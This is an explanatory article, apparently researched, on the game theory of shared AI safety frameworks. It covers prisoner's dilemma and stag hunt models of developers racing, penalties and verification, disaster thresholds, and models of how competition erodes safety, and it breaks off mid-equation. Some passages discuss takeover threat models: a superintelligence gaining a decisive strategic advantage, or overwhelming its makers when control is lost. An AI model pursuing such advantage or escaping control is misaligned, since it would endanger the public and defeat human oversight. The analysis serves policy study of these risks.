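# Positive-Sum and Zero-Sum Incentives in AI Development: When a Shared Safety Framework Benefits Every Party

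## What it means for every party to gain from a safety framework

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors and skilled staff, and the first to reach a new capability may earn far more from it than its rivals. Leaders of several of these companies also believe that a powerful, badly controlled AI system could cause a catastrophe that would hurt careful and careless developers alike. A shared safety framework is a set of rules for several developers, voluntary or legal, that aims to reduce this danger. Whether everyone gains if the developers follow the rules is a separate question from whether each developer gains by following them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides terms for distinguishing the two.

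### What a framework may contain

Under the lightest frameworks, developers test their systems, publish the results and let outsiders check them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources as forms of voluntary coordination, and warns that antitrust law, which restrains agreements between competitors, may deter companies from trying them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary framework of this kind. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

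Laws can impose similar duties on companies that never volunteered. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), three US states had enacted laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, by August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three leading developers, had each published a blueprint for a federal law.

Stricter frameworks set conditions on release or limit the speed of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and that developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits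 on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing. By pacing, Amodei means holding capabilities to the rate at which safety work advances, rather than racing at full speed or halting training. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, describes the same idea in terms of timing, with a government regulating how soon developers in its jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability.

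Developers would give up more under some of these rules than others. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, for agreements between governments, Amodei ranked a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the most feasible, testing before release as harder, and a speed limit on self-improving systems as harder still. The order is probably much the same for agreements between companies. Few customers pay for help with biological weapons, so a ban costs little revenue. Testing takes staff time and perhaps delays release by some weeks, while a speed limit restricts what developers compete on.

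### What counts as a gain

For a developer, a gain is first of all profit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how safety work can both reduce and increase it. Safety work requires spending on data, testing and research, and it may lower a product's performance or prevent a company from building a lucrative system. The company can also lose the advantage of being first. But safety work may make the product more valuable and help the company avoid lawsuits, penalties and damage to its reputation. The paper mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, while acknowledging that they have other motives. Most of those motives, such as the wish not to harm people, favour safety, so the assumption gives something close to a worst case.

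Profit also depends on survival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built a mathematical model of two competing firms in which both interests appear together. If a firm has capability *A* and its rival has capability *B*, the firm earns profit at the rate

*e*^(α*A* − β*B*), with α > β > 0,

until a disaster occurs, after which neither firm earns anything again. A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. Each therefore has something to win from the other and something to lose along with it. Disaster enters this model only as lost profit, and a firm that also cared about the harm to everyone else would have more reason for restraint. Real developers describe their position in similar terms. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus of September 2026 laid out a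 path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) recounted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Some developers also want to influence how the rest of the industry behaves. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts recruits because of it, which pushes rivals to adopt the practice too. He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though he is a chief executive describing his own company. He also acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead speeds up the field. This influence is harder to share than safety because two companies cannot both be in the lead.

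Users want useful and safe products soon, and delay can harm them. Amodei, who argues for slower development, also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to ABC News that people might judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether they run on time and do not crash. But passengers learn about crashes, while AI users often cannot judge the safety of what they buy. Askell and colleagues compare them to people trying to assess aviation software. A framework may therefore benefit users by giving them grounds for trust as well as by making products safer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats user trust and wider adoption as aims of effective regulation.

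Regulators act for users and also for people who never chose the product, such as a pedestrian in front of a car with faulty brakes. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, the sponsors of three state laws put protecting the public first. Regulators usually weigh safety against other goals, however. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) aims to reduce material risks while taking innovation into account, under the motto "trust but verify". Regulators also need credibility, because developers will discount a rule that nobody can enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework that required testing by CAISI, a US government testing centre, before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the test overran its deadline. The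 institute concluded that the rule would bind developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity.

### Why a larger total is not enough

A situation is zero-sum if whatever one party gains the others lose. Two developers bidding for a single government contract of fixed value are in this position, at least with respect to the contract, and no agreement between them can benefit both. A situation is positive-sum if some outcome is better for every party than another outcome. Competition over AI has elements of both. First place is zero-sum because only one company can hold it, but every company gains from avoiding a disaster that would ruin them all.

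Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. A framework from which every party gains meets a slightly stricter standard, because every party must be better off. An increase in the total benefit across the parties is not enough to meet either standard, since one party could still lose.

Suppose that without a framework a leading developer would get 7 units of value and a smaller rival 3, and that with a framework the leader would get 6 and the rival 8. The total rises from 10 to 14, but the leader loses 1 and has good reason to refuse. If the rival pays the leader 2, the leader ends with 8 and the rival with 6, so both are better off than without the framework. Any payment above 1 and below 5 has this effect. Without such a payment, the framework is only what economists call a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, in which the winner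 could compensate the loser but doesn't necessarily do so.

Askell and colleagues similarly argue that when cooperation between AI companies raises the total gain but leaves one company no better off, the companies are more likely to cooperate if they can bargain over how to divide the proceeds. Compensation can also be indirect. The Windfall Clause, a proposal mentioned in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, would share extraordinary profits from AI more broadly, and could in principle reach people who are harmed by AI but own no part of it.

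A safety framework may also harm parties who had no say in it. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. If the critics are right about a particular framework, it leaves newcomers and users worse off, and the signatories' satisfaction does not show that everyone has gained.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed on a set of safety rules. Each can comply or defect, which means breaking the rules, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage. The numbers below are invented and combine everything a developer values, including profit, survival and influence. The first number in each cell is A's.

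| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A defects | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Each party gets 8 if both comply and 5 if both defect. Mutual defection leaves their relative position unchanged but makes their systems more dangerous. Both parties prefer mutual compliance to mutual defection, so the game is positive-sum, and a joint move from defection to compliance is a Pareto improvement that needs no compensation.

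If B complies, A gets 8 by complying and 10 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by defecting. A gets 2 more by defecting in either case, so defection is A's dominant choice, meaning the best choice whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so defection is dominant for B as well. Both therefore defect, and each gets 5.

That result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. A developer that switched to compliance alone would fall from 5 to 3. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 8 to 10 by defecting alone. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by the order of its four payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives that order in the standard notation: the temptation to defect alone (here 10) exceeds the reward for mutual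 cooperation (8), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (5), which exceeds the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone (3).

With these payoffs, more trust between the developers would not make complying the better choice. In Askell and colleagues' model, a company weighs each outcome by how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. If A believes that B will comply with probability *p*, complying is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) to A, or 3 + 5*p*. Defecting is worth 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 5*p*. Defecting is worth 2 more for every value of *p*, so A does better by breaking the rules even if it is certain that B will comply.

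A penalty does help. Suppose that any developer that defects is certain to lose 3 units as a result:

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 8, 8 | 3, 7 |
| A defects | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

A now gets 8 by complying and 7 by defecting if its rival complies, and 3 by complying and 2 by defecting if its rival defects. Compliance is therefore the dominant choice. The same holds for any certain penalty *f* above 2, because 10 − *f* is then less than 8 and 5 − *f* is less than 3. At exactly 2 a developer would be indifferent, and below 2 defection remains dominant. If a defector had only an even chance of being penalized, and judged the risk by the average penalty, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to make compliance dominant.

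The penalty need not be a fine. Askell and colleagues point out that liability for harm and customers' unwillingness to pay for unsafe products also lower the value of defecting. A penalty that works costs the developers nothing in this example, since both comply and neither pays it. They may still have to pay for the audits that make it credible. Each has 3 units to spare for this, the difference between 8 and 5, which Askell and colleagues call the cooperation surplus. If running the framework took more than 3 units from each developer, both would be worse off than with no framework.

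### Two conditions

A framework can be in every developer's interest and still collapse, because each developer may gain by breaking the rules. The participation condition is that a party is better off with the framework in force than without it. Each developer in the example meets this condition, getting 8 with the framework and 5 without it. The compliance condition is that a party is better off keeping the rules than breaking them, given what the others do. Without a penalty, no developer meets this condition, because each gets 8 by keeping the rules and 10 by breaking them. With a penalty above 2 that is certain to be imposed, every developer meets it.

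*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI development as a whole is in this state. If its assumptions about the actors' incentives hold, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, although coordinated restraint would be better for all. Public statements from the industry are consistent with this. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", which is a claim about participation. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In the table, too, a developer that bound itself while its rival stayed free would get 3, less than the 5 it had with no rules. None of this measures the real payoffs, and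 a company can call a slowdown good for everyone without having worked out what it would lose.

A framework can also meet the compliance condition but fail the participation condition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* describes a race between two developers in which, when there is no risk of disaster, each gets 2 per round if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and its rival gets 0.6. Game theorists call this game Deadlock. Being unsafe is the dominant choice, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma, but here both developers earn less when both are safe than when both are unsafe. A penalty above 1.4, if certain to be imposed, would make both comply, and each would drop from 2 to 1. Such a framework might still be good policy if the public gained enough, but the developers would have good reason to lobby against it. A large enough risk of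 disaster changes the order of the payoffs and gives the developers a common interest in restraint.

Users and regulators have to pass the participation test too, and a table of developers' payoffs cannot show whether they do. Two sellers who agree to keep prices high may face the same payoffs as above: 8 each if both hold to the agreement, 10 for one that undercuts the other, and 5 each in a price war. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war, though bad for the sellers, is mostly good for their customers. The public is then better off if the agreement fails. Safety rules benefit users only if removing the danger is worth more to them than the speed, choice and low prices they may lose.

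The compliance condition also applies to regulators, who must actually impose the penalty for the result in the second table to hold. If developers know that a regulator would rather let a violation pass than delay a popular product, their incentives are again those in the first table.

The first table may not describe the developers' real starting incentives. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as saying it expects it would slow or temporarily halt its work if its closest rivals did the same and outsiders could verify it. With the numbers used here, the company would be giving up a payoff of 10 for one of 8. If the company is sincere, it values mutual restraint more than a lead won by defecting, and its situation is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner that cooperates.

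## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will hunt the stag if they expect the other to, and a hare otherwise. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, but both hunters prefer the stag. An agreement between developers in this position depends mainly on their confidence that the others will keep it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it needs penalties for breaking it.

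Two developers racing at full speed could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, so their behavior alone doesn't show which game they are in. Katja Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that AI is not clearly an arms race, even though the participants call it a race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish participant. Which game they are in depends on how much a developer gains from speed and how much danger its speed adds.

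### The argument that no agreement can hold

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed hopes for an international safety treaty as "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He was writing about the United States and China, but others apply the same reasoning to rival companies. It has three premises:

1. First place is decisive. Whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, will dominate everyone else, and a lead of months may be enough.
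2. Losing is ruinous. The runner-up may stay behind permanently.
3. A secret breakout is easy. A party to a treaty could start a crash programme and win before the others respond.

If all three are true, each party has a strong motive to break out and good reason to fear that the other will. Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear arms treaties of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A treaty that took both sides to zero would have been far less stable, because even a small hidden arsenal would have been overwhelming. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on AI would be unstable in the same way.

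*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against a 2026 social media post in which Hunter Ash reached a similar conclusion. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and its ability to fire back deters an attack. Ash wrote that for those who fear advanced AI, building it and firing it are the same act, so a country that refrains from building has nothing to fire back with. If its rival secretly builds a system and keeps control of it, the rival wins. Ash thought restraint could make sense only if the chance of disaster were "well north of 50%".

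### How well the premises hold up

The argument that finishing first would be decisive depends on AI speeding up AI research. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates its research, until that group could interfere with its rivals' projects and build an economic and then a military advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination.

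According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a superintelligence could meet this demanding standard against a major power only if two things were true. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and the system would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. AI that spreads through economies over decades, as electricity did, would probably give no country such an advantage. The assumption of such an advantage is even weaker for companies. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its customers, and that some scholars think these benefits often outweigh those of being first.

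Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and that they would be most likely to lose control during the very rapid progress needed for a decisive lead. Anyone who raises their estimate of the prize because the system would be so powerful should therefore raise their estimate of the danger too.

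The harm from losing depends on who wins. A company beaten by a domestic competitor loses sales and perhaps its independence, while a government may believe that defeat by a hostile power would end the state. Even then, fear of losing leads to a race only when a government also doubts that its rival will hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with survival would build, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one. If inspections reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same government would hold back.

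Katzke and Futerman argue that a secret superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and that whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could add further checks. They concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. Aschenbrenner also has a point that if a few months' lead is decisive, finding the project after a few months is too late. But even if a party could easily break out in secret, whether it would want to depends on its payoffs.

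Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty between close competitors, but he does not rule out every agreement. He expects the United States to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety norms once it is clear that the United States will win.

### RAND's model: the reward for speed against the shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduced the question to a comparison of two quantities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive *A*, and the other will receive *B*.

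If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for the added risk of misuse, war or loss of control.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that does the same can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. By accelerating it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating is therefore better if

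(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the reward for speed, which is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the difference between first and second place. When the rival accelerates, the country can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* if it accelerates too, and *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* if it does not. The cost is the same in both cases, so accelerating is better by the full reward for speed.

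Take *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3. The reward for speed is 0.2 × 80 = 16. With a shared cost of 10, the payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Accelerate | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Accelerating is dominant and both countries end with 50 instead of 60, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 25, the payoffs become:

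| | Rival keeps baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep baseline | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| Accelerate | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

A country now loses 9 by accelerating alone. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. The change occurs at a shared cost of 16.

Acceleration can reach the threshold, an expected loss of 16, by adding only slightly to the chance of disaster. If each country would lose 1,000 in a disaster, ten times the value of first place, an increase of 1.6 percentage points is enough.

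Crossing the threshold makes an agreement possible but not necessarily safe to rely on. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps to the baseline pace, and *c* the shared cost of acceleration. Accelerating always brings a country the reward of 16, but it adds the shared cost only if the rival keeps to the baseline pace, because a rival that accelerates imposes that cost anyway. Restraint is therefore better when *pc* > 16, or *p* > 16/*c*. With a cost of 25, a country must be more than 64% confident that its rival will hold back. With a cost of 17 it needs about 94% confidence, and with a cost of 160 only 10%. This is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections can be far from perfect when a race is dangerous enough.

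It also shows that taking AI more seriously undermines an agreement only if it raises the estimated prize by a larger proportion than the estimated danger. Aschenbrenner's remark that governments convinced enough to fear AI will be equally convinced of its strategic value omits this condition. If that conviction doubles both the reward for speed and the shared cost, to 32 and 50, the required confidence stays at 64%.

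Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a similar division in a different way. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### A threshold for the chance of disaster

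*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* examines how likely a disaster must be for mutual restraint to be stable. Each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that wins and keeps control of its system gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. The winner loses control with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

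If the rival pauses, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Pausing is worth 0, so it is better when *qD* > (1 − *q*)*W*, which rearranges to

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. With *W* = 10 and *D* = 90, the payoffs to one side on either side of the threshold are:

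| Outcome | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses alone | −14 | −26 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt.

The threshold does not depend on the harm from losing to a rival, because a side deciding whether to build against a paused rival is in no danger of losing. The harm does affect how sure a side must be that its rival will pause before pausing is its better choice. With a 20% chance of disaster and the payoffs above, it must be at least 44% sure. If the harm from losing were 50 instead of 10, the threshold would still be 10%, but the side would have to be at least 71% sure. Ash's fear of losing is therefore a reason to insist on better verification, but does not by itself make a treaty impossible.

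The post applies its threshold to AI company leaders, citing Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have each put the danger at 10% or more, and Sam Altman, who has said it is "not zero". It concludes that cooperation should be possible given the leaders' own estimates. That conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of *D* to *W*. At nine to one, someone who puts the danger at exactly 10% is indifferent between building and pausing, and would pause only if certain that the rival would too. At 99 to one, the same person would need to be only 9% confident that the rival would pause.

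Those ratios may suit a person who counts human extinction as a loss to everyone. They fit a company that counts only profit much less well, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company is worth 100, would gain another 300 by winning, and would be wiped out by a disaster. Then *W* is 300, *D* is 100, and the threshold is 75%. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that a company whose losses cannot exceed its ability to pay may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. One reader of the post raised a similar problem with individuals, since a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning about as highly as survival.

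### The extremes, and what restraint means in each model

The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is less bad than that, the game becomes Deadlock when the chance of disaster is very small, and both sides prefer a race to a joint pause. With *W* = 10, *D* = 90 and a loss of 4 for the runner-up, this happens when the chance of disaster is below about 3%. A pause then fails the participation condition for both sides.

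The other extreme is a game called Harmony, in which restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. In the post's basic model this occurs only if disaster is certain, because the model assumes that only the winner's system matters, so a side that joins a race already under way adds nothing to the danger. The author notes in a reply that the result changes if a loser's system can also cause a disaster. In the extreme case, where either system can do so independently and with the same probability, once *q* exceeds *W*/*D* (about 11% in the example), pausing is best even against a rival that builds. A similar change would affect RAND's model, which sets the same loss whether one country accelerates or both do. If the second country's acceleration added more than 16 to that loss, holding back would be the better choice even against an accelerating rival. Two careless developers are plausibly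 more dangerous than one, so both models probably overstate the reasons for joining a race.

The models also differ in what they compare racing with. In RAND's, AGI arrives whatever the countries choose, and restraint means a slower and safer pace. Each country keeps an even chance of finishing first and has an expected payoff of 60. In the LessWrong post, restraint means nobody builds AGI and everyone forgoes the benefits. RAND's version is closer to testing requirements and pacing, and the post's is closer to a moratorium. Even if a moratorium would be unstable at some level of danger, a safety standard might still be stable, because it leaves each developer with most of what it hoped to win.

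### Five ways to make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate. One is a belief about the rival, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the table. The figures below come from RAND's model with a shared cost of 25.

| Factor | What it refers to | Value in the example | Change that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Probability that the rival complies | Must exceed 64% | Higher |
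| Shared upside | Payoff if both comply | 60 | Higher |
| Low exposure | Payoff for complying alone | 19 | Higher |
| Low advantage | Payoff for defecting alone | 51 | Lower |
| Shared downside | Payoff if both defect | 35 | Lower |

Changing any of the four payoffs can reduce the amount of trust needed. If a support scheme raised the payoff for complying alone from 19 to 27, the required confidence would fall from 64% to 47%. If a penalty instead cut the payoff for defecting alone from 51 to 44, the required confidence would fall from 64% to 50%. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. If rivals believed such a pledge, the leader could take time over safety with less risk of OpenAI overtaking it.

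Raising *c*, the shared danger in RAND's model, lowers the payoffs for complying alone, defecting alone and mutual defection by the same amount, and leaves the payoff for mutual compliance unchanged. A greater danger therefore makes defecting alone less attractive, but it gives a developer whose rival is already defecting no more reason to comply.

Askell and colleagues write that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but that the reverse is not always true. A framework with penalties is therefore the safer design when it is unclear which game the developers are in. A framework that relies on openness alone takes fewer resources, but it works only if the danger is above the threshold and the developers know it.

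### Whether shared ruin deters anyone

The threshold results imply that a worse disaster makes restraint easier. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. In this model two players are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy spends *I* and, with probability π, has a safe system worth *V*. With probability 1 − π the system causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

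leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

A player expects the same loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect the choice between them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. But the leader expects a gain only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

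Suppose π = 0.8, *I* = 8 and *D* = 100. The suicide region runs from 10 to 35. A system worth 20 gives the leader −12 and the follower −20, so each player would rather lead. If *D* doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −32 and −40. Leading is still better by 8, but the suicide region now extends to 60.

This result follows from two assumptions. The first is that a player who waits will see its rival deploy. Tan contrasts this with RAND's model, in which countries choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given. The second is that waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster, because the rival's system is just as dangerous.

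RAND's shared cost cancels in the same way when the rival accelerates, so the two models agree about how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. They differ because Tan's comparison of leading with following leaves out the case where both players keep waiting. If that outcome has a value of 0, the example becomes a stag hunt. A player with *D* = 100 should wait if it is at least 40% confident that its rival will. With *D* = 200 it needs only 20% confidence, so a worse disaster again favours restraint. Tan partly accepts this, writing that a leader with reliable proof that its rival cannot yet deploy would go back to weighing the full costs and benefits. But Tan also expects such proof to set off a last-minute sprint once a trailing player learns that the leader is nearly ready.

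The model is most useful for explaining what happens once confidence is lost. Warnings about the size of the disaster then have no effect, and the rules have to treat the leader and the follower differently. Tan proposes requiring only the deployer to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it released a system without independent safety certification. To match the full social cost, the bond would have to be twice *D*. Tan admits nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe, though smaller bonds would still help. The alternative is to share the prize. In the example with *D* = 100, guaranteeing the follower about 42% of the value would delay deployment until the two players together expected to gain from it.

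### When the parties judge the danger differently

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and list this among the limits of their model. When developers see the risks differently, one sufficiently optimistic developer is enough to start the race. Suppose developer X puts the shared cost at 25 and developer Y puts it at 10, while the reward for speed is 16 for both. Y will accelerate whatever X does. If X knows this, it will accelerate too, because it estimates its payoff at 35 if it does and 19 if it doesn't.

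Y would still benefit from an enforced agreement. By its own estimate it gets 60 if both hold back and 50 if both accelerate, so it meets the participation condition and fails only the compliance condition. If the penalty for accelerating were certain to be imposed, a penalty of more than 6 would make restraint Y's best choice when X holds back, and one of more than 16 would make it Y's best choice whatever X does. The developers can therefore both gain from a rule even if they disagree about the size of the danger.

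Mistaken beliefs about a rival can do the same damage as real disagreement. If both developers put the cost at 25 but each thinks the other probably puts it at 10, neither will reach the required 64% confidence, and both will race. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about risk and making shared concerns widely known. Joint testing could help by giving competitors the same evidence about a system's dangers.

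But more alarm does not always help if each developer trusts itself more than its rival. In Tan's model, a player that rates its own chance of a safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70% gains an additional benefit from going first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference. With *D* = 100, this "saviour premium" is 10, and the advantage of leading over following rises from 8 to 18. The player would deploy ahead of a racing rival even if its system had no economic value. Tan attributes this reasoning to Amodei, Musk and Altman, each of whom has presented his company's work as a safeguard against less responsible or less democratic developers. If both players could also keep waiting, the premium would raise the confidence each needs in the other from 40% to 60%.

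## How competition for first place lowers safety, and what a common rule would change

In the games described so far, each developer chooses between two options. Real developers decide how much safety work to do, based partly on how much they value being ahead. Several economists and political scientists have modeled how far competition for first place lowers safety. Their models also give some idea of how much of the lost safety a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, would restore.

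### Caring about the rival's payoff

A relative gain is an improvement in one party's position compared with its rival's. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, studied competitions between states in which winning matters more than doing well. The effect of such a preference is easy to calculate for the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. Suppose each developer subtracts *w* times its rival's payoff from its own, with *w* between 0 and 1, so that *w* = 0 gives the original payoffs:

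| Outcome for one developer | Value | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 8 − 8*w* | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| It defects alone | 10 − 3*w* | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |
| It complies alone | 3 − 10*w* | 3 | −2 | −7 |
| Both defect | 5 − 5*w* | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Each developer now gains 3(1 − *w*) if both comply instead of both defecting. Defecting earns a developer an extra 2 + 5*w* whatever its rival does, so a penalty that is sure to be imposed must exceed that amount to deter it. As *w* rises from 0 to 0.5, the benefit of the agreement halves from 3 to 1.5, while the necessary penalty more than doubles from 2 to 4.5. At *w* = 1, the game is zero-sum.

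Compensation also becomes harder to arrange. In the earlier example of a leader that loses 1 from a framework and a smaller rival that gains 5, any payment between 1 and 5 from the rival to the leader left both better off. With *w* = 0.5, the payment must be between about 2.3 and 3.7, because each side now objects if the other gains more than twice as much as it does.

According to Snidal, concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two parties, but it matters much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors. RAND's model of two countries racing to AGI supports the claim about the type of game only when the danger is large. A shared loss of 25 from a disaster makes the game a stag hunt, but it becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if *w*, the weight given to relative gains, exceeds about 0.22. With a shared loss of 160,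 *w* would have to exceed 0.82. A disaster that hurts both sides equally deters a party less if that party counts its rival's losses as partly its own gain.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). Snidal replied with a further proof of the central result. These arguments do not settle how much weight developers give to relative position, which is an empirical question.

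In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows with α*A* − β*B*, where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. A firm that wants only profit therefore acts as if it subtracted β/α times its rival's capability from its own, even if it has no spite toward that rival.

### How much safety a race removes

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and μ, and chooses any safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

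Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means ability determines who wins and cutting corners helps little.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its system is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when these two amounts are equal, which gives

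*s* = μ/(*en*),

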